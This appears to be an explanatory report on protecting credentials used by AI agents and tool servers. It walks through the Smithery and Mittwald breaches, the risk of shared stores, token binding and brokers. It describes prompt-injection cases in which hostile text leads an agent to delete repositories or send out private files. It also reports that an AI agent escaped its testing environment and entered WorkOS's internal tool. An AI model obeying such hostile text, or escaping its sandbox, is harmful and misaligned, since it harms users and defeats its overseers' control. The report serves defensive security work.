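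A broker can't tell whether a permitted request is one the user wanted. If hostile text leads Maria's agent to request the deletion of a repository, the broker will add her key as it does for any other request. Kenney and colleagues rated the danger from connections with too many permissions at 20 out of 25 without the broker and 15 with it. For keys that users paste into prompts, the rating fell from 25 to 4. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because moving a key doesn't reduce what it permits.

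OAuth can reduce those permissions if the upstream service offers narrow scopes, and it replaces the permanent key with tokens that expire. But the tokens still need secure storage. If Maria's local server keeps a refresh token in a plain-text file, malware can steal it as easily as an API key and may be able to use it for months, so she would still need a keychain or a broker to protect it.

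## What happens when one platform holds many customers' credentials?

A keychain protects one person's keys. To protect a whole company's keys, brokers, secret managers and shared tool servers must gather them in one place, and a hosting platform may do this for thousands of companies. This is called credential concentration, and it means that one breach exposes many users or services. Researchers demonstrated the danger in 2025 at Smithery, a platform that hosts tool servers. In 2026 an attacker did damage through a tool server at Mittwald, a German web host.

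### Smithery: from a build setting to 3,243 applications

Smithery began as a registry, a public catalogue of tool servers, and also runs many of the listed servers itself on machines rented from the cloud provider Fly.io. A developer submits a repository containing a server's code. Smithery packages the code into an image, a file with everything the program needs to run, and starts it for customers. A customer who uses a hosted server for web searches sends it a key for the search service.

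GitGuardian found a flaw in the packaging step while studying these servers for another project. The researchers turned it into control of nearly everything Smithery hosted:

1. Each repository includes a configuration file in which the developer names the folder to build from. Smithery accepted any folder, even one outside the repository.
2. The researchers submitted a test server and gave the folder as "..", which means one level up. On Smithery's build machine, this was the home directory of the account that ran the builds.
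3. The researchers had also written the build instructions, which copied that directory and sent a list of its files to an outside address. A second build sent the contents of one file, which held a token for Fly.io's image registry, the store for finished images.
4. Fly.io uses the same type of credential for its registry and for the interface that controls running machines. Only the permissions behind a particular token keep the two apart, and this token had both. It listed 3,243 applications and let the researchers run commands on a hosted server with full control of the machine.
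5. On one hosted server, they installed a program that records network traffic. A customer's request arrived with an API key for the Brave search service in its web address.

The researchers discovered the build flaw on 10 June 2025, completed the attack on 13 June and told Smithery the same day. Smithery replaced the token and partly fixed the flaw on 14 June, and finished the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account in October. French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, also reports no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Neither account covers which records Smithery checked or how long the flaw had existed, so the lack of evidence is reassuring but not conclusive.

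The token gave access to 3,243 applications, most of them tool servers and some part of Smithery's own infrastructure. GitGuardian captured traffic from only one server, but estimates that an attacker could have obtained the secrets of thousands of customers. To collect them by recording traffic, an attacker would have had to repeat the step on each server and wait for customers to call it, so the number of stolen secrets would have grown the longer the attack went unnoticed.

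The researchers took the Brave key as it arrived, and a token that Smithery used for its own work connected the 3,243 applications. The attack didn't involve a central database of customer keys, so a platform that never stores customers' keys could still expose all of them. Someone in control of the servers could also have misled customers' agents by putting hostile instructions into tool results, without taking any keys.

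### Mittwald: eight days with customers' tokens

Mittwald hosts websites, mostly for web agencies, which manage them through a control panel called mStudio. Mittwald's tool server let customers' AI agents do the same work, such as creating a project or setting up a database. Before the breach, Mittwald told customers in its *MCP Integration* documentation that the tokens carried specific permissions, expired automatically and could be revoked at any time.

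KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) and David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarize the company's own account of the attack:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests a flaw in the tool server |
| From 23 October | The attacker registers test accounts, uses the platform like a normal customer and tries simple attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
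| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, traces it to the tool server and switches the server off |
| 5 November | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker, and suspends mStudio logins, remote command-line access (SSH) and new orders |
| 6 November | Investigators have examined 56 compromised projects, and repeated scans find no others |
| 7 November | Mittwald restores mStudio and SSH, and publishes its account |

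The attacker went undetected for two weeks after first testing the flaw, and for eight days after breaking in. The first test came on an evening when administrators everywhere were busy with PHP2Shell, a vulnerability in the PHP programming language. Mittwald says the attacker disguised the preparations as ordinary customer activity.

The attacker read session tokens, which a service issues after a login to keep the user logged in. Each token gave access to mStudio with its owner's rights, including every project the owner could reach. A second login factor gave no protection because the owner had already passed that check when the service issued the token. According to Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt* (2026), some projects showed traces of access to files, databases or mailboxes. Mittwald found no sign that anyone had published customer data.

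Mittwald's count of 56 covers compromised projects, not stolen tokens, so it may understate the exposure. The company told everyone who had used the tool server after 27 October to assume a compromise, even if their projects showed no traces of one. It has not published how many people this covers. An agency's token could also give access to several clients' websites, and those clients may never have heard of the tool server.

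The company revoked all tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. It also contacted affected customers, called in outside investigators and informed the authorities. Customers had more to do themselves:

- change their mStudio password and turn on a second factor;
- look for API keys, project tokens, SSH keys and SSH users that they hadn't created;
- replace any passwords and keys for outside services that they had stored in their projects;
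- warn the other users of those projects.

The third task shows how a breach spreads. A project's files may contain a mail account password or a payment service key, and revoking an mStudio token doesn't invalidate either one.

The theft is hard to reconcile with the specific permissions promised in the documentation. Customers may have approved nearly everything at login, or the server may have held a broader token than the one it gave to the customer's agent. The published accounts don't settle this.

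### What is still unknown about the Mittwald attack

Mittwald has not explained the flaw. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it could be in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library. The company promised a detailed report for the week of 9 November, but KIberblick found that it had still not been published on 13 November.

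Mittwald's README for the server describes 116 tools and a separate login component, which shares a store of user sessions with the tool server. This shared store would explain how one flaw could expose many people's tokens, although the company hasn't said that the attacker read them from there.

The setup described in the README also meets three of the four conditions for the consent attack on OAuth proxies: one upstream identity, dynamic client registration and no consent screen of the proxy's own. But that attack needs a click from each victim, and Mittwald describes an attacker who read tokens directly from the server. The date is another possible lead, because the attacker first tested the flaw one day after the maintainers of MCP's TypeScript library published five advisories. Mittwald's server runs on Node.js, where developers most often use that library. The timing may be a coincidence,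 and no published evidence connects the attack to the advisories.

The evidence that the attacker used AI is thin. Managing director Robert Meyer pointed to the logs, where steps that would take a person much longer were sometimes only seconds apart. An ordinary script would leave the same pattern. The company did not immediately answer when The Record asked how it could tell AI tools from scripts.

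Another attack, in the night before 12 November, exploited a flaw in Mittwald's company website instead. Mittwald took the site offline and again suspended mStudio and SSH as a precaution. It found no evidence of access to internal systems and restored the services on 13 November. The tool server had been off since 4 November and stayed off, so this attack is not evidence about tool servers.

### One service or hundreds

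Smithery ran servers for other companies' services, while Mittwald ran one for its own. GitGuardian treats these as separate hosting models with different risks, and the two cases suggest how the consequences differ.

Mittwald could cancel every stolen token because it had issued them. Smithery could replace its own Fly.io token but not a customer's Brave key, which only the customer or Brave could cancel. A breach at Smithery could also have given access to hundreds of unrelated services, while the Mittwald tokens gave access to Mittwald accounts and any secrets customers had left in them. Having the upstream service run the tool server therefore doesn't prevent a breach, but it limits how far one can spread.

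Other platforms have exposed customers' accounts in a similar way. Klue, a service for researching competitors, connects to its customers' sales systems. On 12 June 2026 it identified unauthorized activity in the infrastructure behind these connections. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the intruder reached data in Salesforce, a sales database, and in other sales platforms. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the intruder used OAuth tokens and that at least five cybersecurity companies confirmed the breach had affected them. These companies presumably protected their own logins with care, but that didn't stop the intruder from using tokens held by their supplier. Thieves had used the same approach in 2025 against Salesloft, which also stored access to its customers' Salesforce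 data.

A breach at a shared platform doesn't always reach every customer. OpenCode, which makes an AI coding agent, disclosed a smaller incident in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), a breach of the company's Console service may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of users. The company told those users to revoke the keys.

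### A model with 3,000 customers

A simple calculation shows the difference between the average loss and the chance of a disaster. Suppose 3,000 customers each have one credential. In the first arrangement, each customer keeps the credential in a separate store, and each store has an independent 1% chance of a breach in any year. In the second, all 3,000 credentials are in one shared store, which also has a 1% yearly chance of a breach. Any breach exposes everything in the store.

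The expected number of stolen credentials per year is the same:

- separate stores: 3,000 × 0.01 = 30;
- shared store: 0.01 × 3,000 = 30.

An individual customer faces the same 1% risk either way, but the losses are grouped differently. With separate stores, the number of customers who lose a credential each year has a standard deviation of √(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 5.4, and falls between 20 and 40 in roughly 19 years out of 20. The chance of 60 or more customers losing one in a single year is about one in a million, and the chance of all 3,000 losing one is 0.01 to the power of 3,000, which is effectively zero.

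Each year, the shared store has a 1% chance of losing every credential and otherwise loses none. The standard deviation of its annual losses is about 298, roughly 55 times that of separate stores. Over ten years, the chance of at least one total loss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

Losing 3,000 credentials at once can do more harm than losing the same number over a century, because every customer has to find and replace a key in the same week and the thief can pick out the most valuable accounts. But a platform that detects a breach can warn everyone, as Mittwald did, whereas many of the 30 separate victims might never learn of theirs. The model includes the number of thefts but not how long each thief keeps access.

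The shared store is unlikely to have the same 1% chance in reality. Attackers will put more effort into a store with 3,000 credentials, but its operator can also afford a security team. Let *N* be the number of customers, *p* the yearly chance for a separate store, *a* the factor by which attackers' greater interest raises that chance, and *d* the factor by which better defences lower it. As long as the resulting chance stays well below 100%, the expected loss from the shared store is

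*N* × *p* × *a* / *d*.

Here are some illustrative values:

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected loss | Yearly chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | 1% each | 30 | Practically zero |
| Shared, no other change | 1% | 30 | 1% |
| Shared, five times the risk from attackers' interest | 5% | 150 | 5% |
| Shared, defences ten times as good | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |
| Shared, both changes | 0.5% | 15 | 0.5% |

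The shared store has a lower expected loss when *d* is greater than *a*. In the last row, it halves the average loss, and each customer is safer. But the group has a one in 200 chance each year of losing everything. Someone choosing for a single small company might reasonably accept that risk. A regulator, or an upstream service whose customers all use the same platform, has more reason to worry.

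Assuming that separate stores fail independently probably makes them look safer than they are. Many companies run the same software, so one flaw can open many stores. For example, Netzwoche's *Hacker erbeuten mit gefälschter KI-Bibliothek Anmeldedaten bekannter Grosskonzerne* (2026) reports that hackers accessed company data through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a program that companies install to manage their connections to language models. The attack affected almost 2,500 organizations, and a leaked archive contained credentials.

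The model can include this as a 0.5% yearly chance of a common flaw that opens half of the separate stores. The expected loss then rises from 30 to about 37 credentials a year, with a one in 200 chance of losing about 1,500 in a single year. Separate stores still avoid total loss better than one shared store, but they no longer rule out a very large loss. To make the stores truly independent, customers would also need to run different software, or at least update it at different times.

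### Walls between customers

A platform can recover some of the benefit of separate stores by dividing its customers into groups. Suppose it creates 30 groups of 100 customers, each group with its own machines and storage, and the chance of a breach somewhere on the platform stays at 1% a year. If a breach reaches only one group, the expected loss falls from 30 credentials a year to 1.

Now suppose that one breach in five also exposes an internal credential that works in every group. The expected loss becomes

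0.01 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 3,000) = 6.8.

The internal credential accounts for 6 of the 6.8. Making the groups smaller would barely help, because most of the remaining loss comes from breaches that bypass the separation between groups.

Smithery, for example, hosted its servers on Fly.io, which uses hardware virtualization to isolate programs as if each had its own computer. A flaw in one server should not have exposed the others, but the researchers didn't have to break the isolation because Smithery's token could run commands on either side of it. The isolation also didn't separate customers who used the same server. Everyone who used the same search server sent their keys to the same program, so anyone who controlled that program could record all their keys.

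Isolation between customers has to cover several places:

- **Running programs:** each customer's calls should go to a process that other customers' calls can't reach.
- **Stored data:** a request for one customer should not be able to read another customer's records, even if the code contains a mistake.
- **Builds:** if customers can submit code, the platform should build it on a temporary machine that holds no other customer's files.
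- **Responses:** the platform must return each result to the client that asked for it.

A shared server can send a response to the wrong customer, a risk that is easy to overlook. KIberblick described a flaw in MCP's TypeScript library that sent one client's results to another. Running a separate process for each customer would have prevented such mix-ups between customers, because each process would have handled only one customer's connections.

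Full separation costs money. A process for each customer uses memory even when idle, and 3,000 databases are harder to update than one. Platforms therefore tend to share components, and a session store is a natural one to share because every part of the login needs it. As a compromise, a platform can divide customers into groups that each share components, and it can give its most sensitive customers a group of their own.

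### Separate encryption keys

Encrypting the store helps only if the thief doesn't also get the key. With one key for all customers, anyone who obtains it can read every credential. A common alternative gives each customer a separate data key and protects those keys with a master key in another system:

1. Maria saves a credential on the platform. The platform encrypts it with Maria's data key.
2. A key service encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service. The platform stores both encrypted values.
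3. When Maria's agent calls a tool, the platform sends her encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the request and returns the usable key.
4. The platform decrypts Maria's credential, makes the upstream call, and deletes the decrypted copies from memory.

A thief who copies the database or an old backup gets nothing readable. This helps a lot because backups are often easier to reach than running systems. If Maria's data key leaks, the thief can read her credentials but not Tom's.

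An intruder on the running server is much harder to stop. The server has permission to use the key service, so the intruder can submit the encrypted keys one after another and get all 3,000 back decrypted. To limit the theft, the key service can require proof that the customer is present, such as the access token that arrived with the customer's call. The intruder then gets only the credentials of customers who call during the break-in. If a different 100 customers called each day, an intruder who stayed for eight days would get 800 of the 3,000. The key service can also limit the number of requests and raise an alarm when one server suddenly requests hundreds of keys.

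Overnight jobs are a problem for this design because they run when no customer is present to provide a token. The platform has to let those jobs use stored credentials on their own authority, and an intruder may be able to use them the same way.

Encryption in storage would not have protected the Brave key at Smithery either, because the researchers recorded it on its way into the server, in a form the server could read. A broker that added the key to outgoing requests would have kept it from the hosted program, but an attacker could still have made searches at the customer's expense during the break-in.

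### Narrow internal credentials

Platforms need their own credentials to start machines, upload images and read databases. They can be more valuable than any customer's, as the Smithery token was. The build machine presumably had the token to upload finished images, a job that didn't require permission to run commands on 3,243 applications.

Removing the extra permission would have stopped the attack at its fourth step. Even so, a token that can upload any image may let a thief replace other developers' servers with altered copies. A safer token would work only for the image being built and expire when the build ends. If the cloud provider uses different types of credential for different jobs, a platform can't grant both kinds of access by mistake.

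The same problem occurs inside companies that use tool servers for their own work. Chainstack, which runs infrastructure for blockchain applications, disclosed a breach in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that one of Chainstack's tool servers required no login and had full administrative rights over a cluster of development machines. The attacker then used compromised machine identities, the credentials that programs use to identify themselves, to enter parts of the production system and query a database that held customers' names and email addresses.

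A development system that holds no customer data is still effectively part of production if one of its credentials also works there, so a company may underestimate its risk. Operators can look for such connections by listing everything a thief could do with each internal credential. For the token on Smithery's build machine, the list would have included access to every hosted server.

### Do gateways and vaults only move the problem?

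Many vendors sell central systems as a remedy for scattered keys. A gateway sits between agents and tool servers so a company can check and record every call in one place. A token vault stores credentials and either releases them to authorized agents or uses them on the agents' behalf. Critics say both recreate the concentration that made Smithery and Mittwald attractive targets, and recent attacks are good evidence for this.

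LiteLLM, the program with the tampered release, is also a gateway for tool calls. On 2 September 2026, one of its flaws, CVE-2026-59822, entered the KEV catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) explains that a fallback in the login code replaced the caller's identity with an empty record, so the check "failed open", admitting callers it should have refused. Known use by attackers is stronger evidence of danger than the laboratory demonstrations behind most published flaws in tool servers.

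The security company Wiz also set up decoy systems to see what attackers would do. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers tried to steal credentials, run commands and mine cryptocurrency on LiteLLM and MCP servers. Decoys can show that attackers are looking for such systems, but not how often they get into well-defended ones.

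Attackers have a financial motive. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes the theft of AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running language models at someone else's expense. A gateway that holds keys to several AI providers is therefore worth attacking even if it has no access to private data. In the model, this raises *a*.

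One of the companies in that report, WorkOS, sells both login software for tool servers and a vault for customers' secrets. An intruder got into one of its internal tools in October 2026. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identifies the intruder as a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its testing environment. The incident shows that a specialist security company can fail to keep out an intruder, even one that nobody sent, but access to an internal tool doesn't mean access to the vault, so it isn't evidence that stored secrets leaked.

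The objection is weaker as an argument for going back to keys in text files. Those files leak too, as GitGuardian's search of public GitHub showed, and most small companies don't have anyone watching their developers' laptops for theft. If a vault makes a breach ten times less likely and attackers' interest makes it five times more likely, its customers are still better off on average. The trouble is that buyers can't easily measure either number. They can, however, find out how the vault works, and three designs with the same name may expose very different amounts:

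| Design | What an intruder on the running system can take |
|---|---|
| The vault hands stored credentials to agents or tool servers | Every credential that the vault will release, for use anywhere until someone revokes it |
| The vault keeps the credentials and makes the upstream calls itself | Data from calls made during the break-in, and the credentials too if the intruder can read the vault's memory or storage |
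| The vault stores no user tokens and exchanges each user's token when a call arrives | Tokens for users who call during the break-in, and possibly the vault's own credential |

The last design leaves the least to steal, but many upstream services don't accept token exchange. A vault that has to support older services will probably hold some static keys whatever its design.

A company can also decide which credentials to put in a vault. Losing a key for public weather data would be a nuisance, while losing a refresh token for the finance director's mailbox could be a disaster. If the mailbox token is in the same vault as AI provider keys, a thief who wants the keys may get the token too. The company could put the token in a separate vault with its own administrators and internal credentials, or not connect that mailbox to an agent at all. A second vault means more work and another system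 that can fail, so it makes sense only for the few credentials whose loss the company couldn't easily repair.

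## How much do short-lived and bound tokens limit a theft?

Besides storing its credentials more safely, a company can make each one less useful to a thief, usually by making tokens expire soon or tying them to a cryptographic key that the thief doesn't have. Both measures work well against someone who copies a token and leaves, but much less well against an intruder who keeps access to the system.

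### One stolen copy, or eight days of them

If a thief copies a one-hour access token at a random moment, the token has between zero and sixty minutes left, so the thief can use it for thirty minutes on average, or *L*/2 for a lifetime of *L*. A static API key works until someone revokes it. If that takes a year, the thief has 8,760 hours, about 17,500 times as long.

A script can download a mailbox in thirty minutes, so a short token lifetime limits how long a theft lasts better than it limits how much the thief takes.

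A short lifetime helps most when the thief is slow. Suppose a server logs a token at a uniformly random point in its lifetime of *L* minutes, and a thief finds it *d* minutes later. The chance that the token still works is 1 − *d*/*L*, and the average time left, counting dead tokens as zero, is (*L* − *d*)²/(2*L*). If tokens last an hour, half still work after a thirty-minute delay, with an average of 7.5 minutes left across all tokens, and none work after an hour's delay.

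CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41495* records a credential leak through the logs of n8n-MCP, a tool server for the automation software n8n. Before version 2.47.11, the server logged details of incoming requests even when the caller failed to log in. The logs could contain both bearer tokens and customers' API keys. By the time a log was a day old, any one-hour tokens in it would have expired, but the API keys would probably still work.

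Now suppose the thief stays inside the server for eight days, as at Mittwald, and reads each new token as it arrives. If Maria's agent works around the clock, the intruder always has a valid one:

| Credential | Average access after one copy | Average access for an intruder who stays eight days |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token | 2.5 minutes | 192 hours and 2.5 minutes |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 192 hours and 30 minutes |
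| 24-hour token | 12 hours | 204 hours |
| Static key | Until someone revokes it | 192 hours, and then until someone revokes it |

Cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes shortens the single theft by 92% and the eight-day theft by about 0.2%.

Token lifetime matters more for people who rarely use the server. If Maria makes one call a day and the server gets a new token for each, then over eight days the intruder has eight hours of access with one-hour tokens but only eight minutes with one-minute tokens. This holds only if the server can't get tokens without her. If it stores her refresh token, the intruder can use her account at any time.

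### Refresh tokens

RFC 9700, the IETF's OAuth security guidance, calls refresh tokens an attractive target. A refresh token represents all the access that a user granted to a client, and a thief can use it to keep obtaining new access tokens. If the refresh token lasts 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average, however short-lived each access token is.

The guidance therefore requires authorization servers to weigh the risk when deciding whether to issue refresh tokens to a client. Refresh tokens should also expire after a period without use.

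What a thief can do with a stolen refresh token depends on the client. A remote tool server usually has a client secret for the upstream service and must present it with each refresh token, so a thief who copies only the server's token database can't redeem the refresh tokens in it. A desktop application normally has no such secret and is a "public client", for which the authorization server must either tie refresh tokens to a key or rotate them.

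Rotation means that each refresh token works once:

1. Maria's desktop client sends its refresh token, R1. The authorization server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. It invalidates R1 but remembers that both came from the same login.
2. A thief who copied R1 earlier now tries to use it.
3. The authorization server recognises a used token and revokes R2. The thief gets nothing, and Maria has to log in again.

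The result is worse if the thief refreshes first:

1. At 9:05 the thief copies R1 and uses it immediately, receiving an access token and R2.
2. Maria's client still has R1. It sends R1 at 10:00, when its own access token expires.
3. The authorization server sees a used token but can't tell whether Maria or the thief sent it. It revokes whichever refresh token is now active, which locks out both of them.
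4. The thief's last access token works until it expires. If the thief refreshed again at 9:59, that is 10:59.

The thief has had almost two hours, and the theft was detected only because Maria's client tried to refresh. If she had closed her laptop for a two-week holiday, the thief could have continued the whole time. A fixed end date for the whole login would help, but a limit on inactivity wouldn't, because the thief's own refreshes count as activity. Shorter access tokens also help, because they make Maria's client refresh more often and so expose the theft sooner.

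Rotation also makes old copies less useful to a thief. Suppose a thief takes last night's backup, which holds 500 refresh tokens for public clients, and 400 of those clients have refreshed since. Only 100 of the tokens still work, and trying any of the others raises an alarm. A legitimate client can raise the same alarm by accident. If the network drops the reply that contains R2, Maria's client will try R1 again, which looks like theft.

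The July 2026 Model Context Protocol rules require authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, but only recommend short-lived access tokens and don't define "short". These rules cover only the login to the tool server. The upstream service sets its own token lifetimes, so a tool server can follow every MCP rule and still store an upstream refresh token that lasts for months.

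### Tokens tied to a key

A bearer token works for anyone who has it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to tie a token to one client's key. The client creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one when it asks for a token. The authorization server records a hash of the public key with the token, often inside it. With every call, the client then sends the token and a new "proof", a short statement signed with the private key:

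| Field in the proof | What it contains | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `htm` and `htu` | The HTTP method and address of the request | Use of the proof at another address |
| `iat` | The time when the client made the proof | Use of an old proof |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Use of the same proof twice, if the server remembers identifiers |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Use of the proof with a different token |
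| `nonce` | A recent value from the server, if it supplies one | Use of proofs that someone prepared long in advance |

Suppose an attacker finds Maria's token and an old proof in a log. The token alone fails because the server requires a proof. The attacker can sign a new proof with another key, but that key's hash doesn't match the one recorded with Maria's token, so the server returns a 401 error. The old proof fails at any address other than the one it was signed for, and fails everywhere once it is older than the server allows.

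This would also have stopped the earlier attack in which someone used Maria's file token at the expense server, even without an audience check, provided that the server checked the proof. Fett and colleagues consider key binding the more practical defence because many organizations have found separate audiences too cumbersome.

The proof covers a request's method and address but not its contents, which is a larger gap for tool servers than for most web services. An MCP client normally sends all its tool calls to the same address by the same method, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. Someone who captures the token and a fresh proof from a call that reads an issue could therefore use them in a call that deletes a repository. A tool server can block this by accepting each proof's identifier only once, unless the altered call arrives first.

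Binding also depends on the server that receives the token. According to the IETF's DPoP standard, a server that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept a bound token as an ordinary bearer token. A server that supports both bound and bearer tokens must refuse a bound token that arrives without its proof. Even before every tool server supports DPoP, authorization servers can issue ordinary access tokens and still bind a public client's refresh token, which is the more valuable of the two.

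Mutual TLS does a similar job at the level of the encrypted connection. In ordinary HTTPS, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. This happens within the connection itself, so there is no signed proof in the logs for a thief to find. The authorization server ties the token to the certificate's fingerprint, and the receiving service checks that the fingerprint matches the client's certificate.

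Many services place a proxy in front of the application, and the encrypted connection ends there, so the proxy has to pass the certificate's details on in a header. It must also remove any such header from incoming requests, or an attacker could forge one.

### When the thief can use the key

Key binding fails if an attacker obtains the key as well as the token. An example command in Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* reads the private key from a file in the agent's environment. An intruder who could read both that file and the token could pass the key check.

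A hardware security module makes the key harder to steal because it signs on request without releasing the key. An intruder can therefore use the key only while inside the system. A module would not have shortened the intruder's eight days at Mittwald, but the tokens would have become useless to the intruder afterwards.

The intruder might try to get around this by signing a stock of proofs with future dates before leaving. A server can prevent that by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server supplies. Even without that requirement, a proof for a call works only with an access token that existed when the proof was signed, because the proof contains a hash of the token.

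Binding the client's token also protects only the connection between the client and the tool server. An intruder on the tool server can't replay Maria's token at another service, because the server never has her client's private key. But the intruder can use the server's upstream tokens, along with any keys the server uses for them. An operator who wants to protect Maria's account at the code host has to consider the tool server's connection to that host separately.

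Neither form of binding helps against hostile text. If an issue on a public repository persuades Maria's agent to copy private files, her client signs those requests as it signs any others. Gallo argues formally that binding restricts who may present a token, but the holder can still use it for something the original request didn't authorize.

### Support in late 2026

Google Cloud has one of the most complete versions of token binding among large providers. Its Agent Identity service gives each agent a certificate that lasts 24 hours and binds the agent's Google Cloud tokens to that certificate. Agents use mutual TLS when they call Google's services directly or connect to its gateway, and DPoP for calls beyond the gateway. A default policy enforces both. According to Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security*, a check at the gateway confirms that the agent has certificate-bound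 tokens and is using mutual TLS.

That protection doesn't automatically extend to other companies' services. To use Jira or GitHub, an agent gets an OAuth token or API key through Google's credential manager, and anyone who obtains an ordinary API key can use it, wherever it is stored.

MCP doesn't yet include DPoP. A DPoP proposal, SEP-1932, was in review when the Model Context Protocol maintainers published their March 2026 roadmap. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November still lists finishing the DPoP specification as a task for the coming months, and says existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". The maintainers have moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 and haven't promised that it will include DPoP.

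Developers can start earlier with add-ons. Frontegg, a login software company, publishes a package that adds DPoP to the client side of MCP's development kit. The authorization server must also issue bound tokens, and the tool server must check them. To see whether the authorization server supports DPoP, a developer can look for `dpop_signing_alg_values_supported` in its metadata.

### How a credential broker works

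The broker described earlier adds a static key to each request. If the upstream service can issue narrow tokens, a broker can protect a refresh token in a similar way:

1. Maria's agent asks the tool server to read an issue in maria/game.
2. The tool server proves its identity to the broker and describes the call.
3. The broker checks its rules. It then uses Maria's stored refresh token to get an upstream token that can only read maria/game and expires after one minute.
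4. The tool server makes the call with that token.

A thief who copies the token at a random moment can use it for thirty seconds on average, and only on one repository. If the upstream service doesn't offer tokens this narrow, the broker can make the call itself and return only the result.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes giving the agent permission for a limited action, such as a web request in a fixed format, which a broker then carries out. The permission works only within its session, so a copy is useless elsewhere. This resembles Hardy's capabilities, since the agent gets access to one operation instead of a credential that gives access to everything. The paper describes a prototype with an MCP adapter and a plan for testing it, so it is better evidence of how such a broker could work than of how well it resists attack.

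*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement for healthcare. Each agent's container has a sidecar, a companion container that holds all the keys. The agent sends its requests to a local address, where the sidecar adds the right key. An earlier audit had found credentials scattered across shell settings, .env files and configuration files that any user could read.

The sidecar also limits where the agent can send requests, how large they can be and how often it can send them. These limits matter because an attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the sidecar. With a limit of 60 calls an hour, for example, an attacker who stayed for eight days could make 11,520 calls. That would be enough to read a small company's customer records one at a time, but the calls could go only to permitted destinations, and the attacker would not get the keys.

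### One call through Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic described a working broker in April 2026. Its Managed Agents service runs agents for customers and uses a sandbox to execute the code the agents write. An earlier design kept the credentials in the same environment as that code. hi120ki explains in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that hostile text only had to get the agent to read its environment variables.

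Anthropic considered giving the agent narrower tokens but objected that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, which becomes less safe as the model improves. It moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach instead. If Maria has connected the agent to a tool server for her code host, a call now takes this route:

1. Maria's OAuth tokens for the tool server are in a vault outside the sandbox.
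2. She asks about her open issues. Claude chooses a tool, and the call goes to a dedicated proxy with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the session token to find Maria's OAuth token in the vault.
4. The proxy adds the OAuth token to the call and sends it to the tool server.
5. The result comes back to Claude. Neither the model nor the code in the sandbox has seen the OAuth token.

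Pluto Security tested the service and called the vault the service's strongest security property. It also found that the sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default. Hostile text can't make the agent reveal Maria's token, but it could make the agent fetch her private files through the proxy and send them elsewhere. Customers can reduce this risk by switching to the limited network setting.

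The design protects the token from the agent but not from the tool server, which receives it in step 4 and then uses its own upstream credentials. To keep those credentials from an intruder on the tool server, its operator would need another broker between the tool server and the code host. Each broker also stores credentials, which makes it a target for thieves.

Some proposals also try to deal with misled agents. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines hardware keys, limits that a person signs in advance, and approval of individual actions. It relies on the approvals to stop an unwanted payment, which brings back the problem of users who approve everything.

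### Four measures against four attackers

The table applies when the log reader sees requests to the tool server some hours after they are sent, the database copier gets stored tokens but no private keys or client secrets, and the broker runs on a separate machine. "Hostile text" means an attacker who never has a credential but misleads the agent into using its own.

| Measure | Reader of logs | Copier of the token database | Intruder inside the running server | Hostile text |
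|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short life | Strong: most access tokens have expired | Weak if the database holds usable refresh tokens | Very weak: new tokens keep arriving | None |
| Rotation | Little effect, because refresh tokens don't normally appear in these requests | Moderate: old copies fail, but a current one works until the honest client refreshes | None while the intruder can read the current token | None |
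| Key binding | Strong, if the receiving service checks it | Strong against the copied tokens | None during the break-in; a hardware key stops later use | None |
| Broker | Strong for long-lived secrets, which never reach the server | Strong, unless the thief copies the broker's database | Moderate: the intruder can make permitted calls but can't take the stored secrets | Limited: rules can block some actions, but not misuse of a permitted one |

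## How are an integration's credentials revoked after a compromise?

A token that expires in an hour limits the damage from a theft even if nobody notices the theft. Once someone notices, the company can also revoke credentials, which means cancelling them before they expire. An agent integration usually has several credentials in several places, and cancelling one often leaves the others working.

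### What revocation cancels

When Maria approves an application, the authorization server records a grant, her permission for that client to have that access. The client's refresh and access tokens all depend on the grant. Maria can often delete it herself on the service's settings page. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define a standard request that lets the client cancel its own tokens:

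1. The client sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address and identifies itself, with its client secret if it has one.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to this client.
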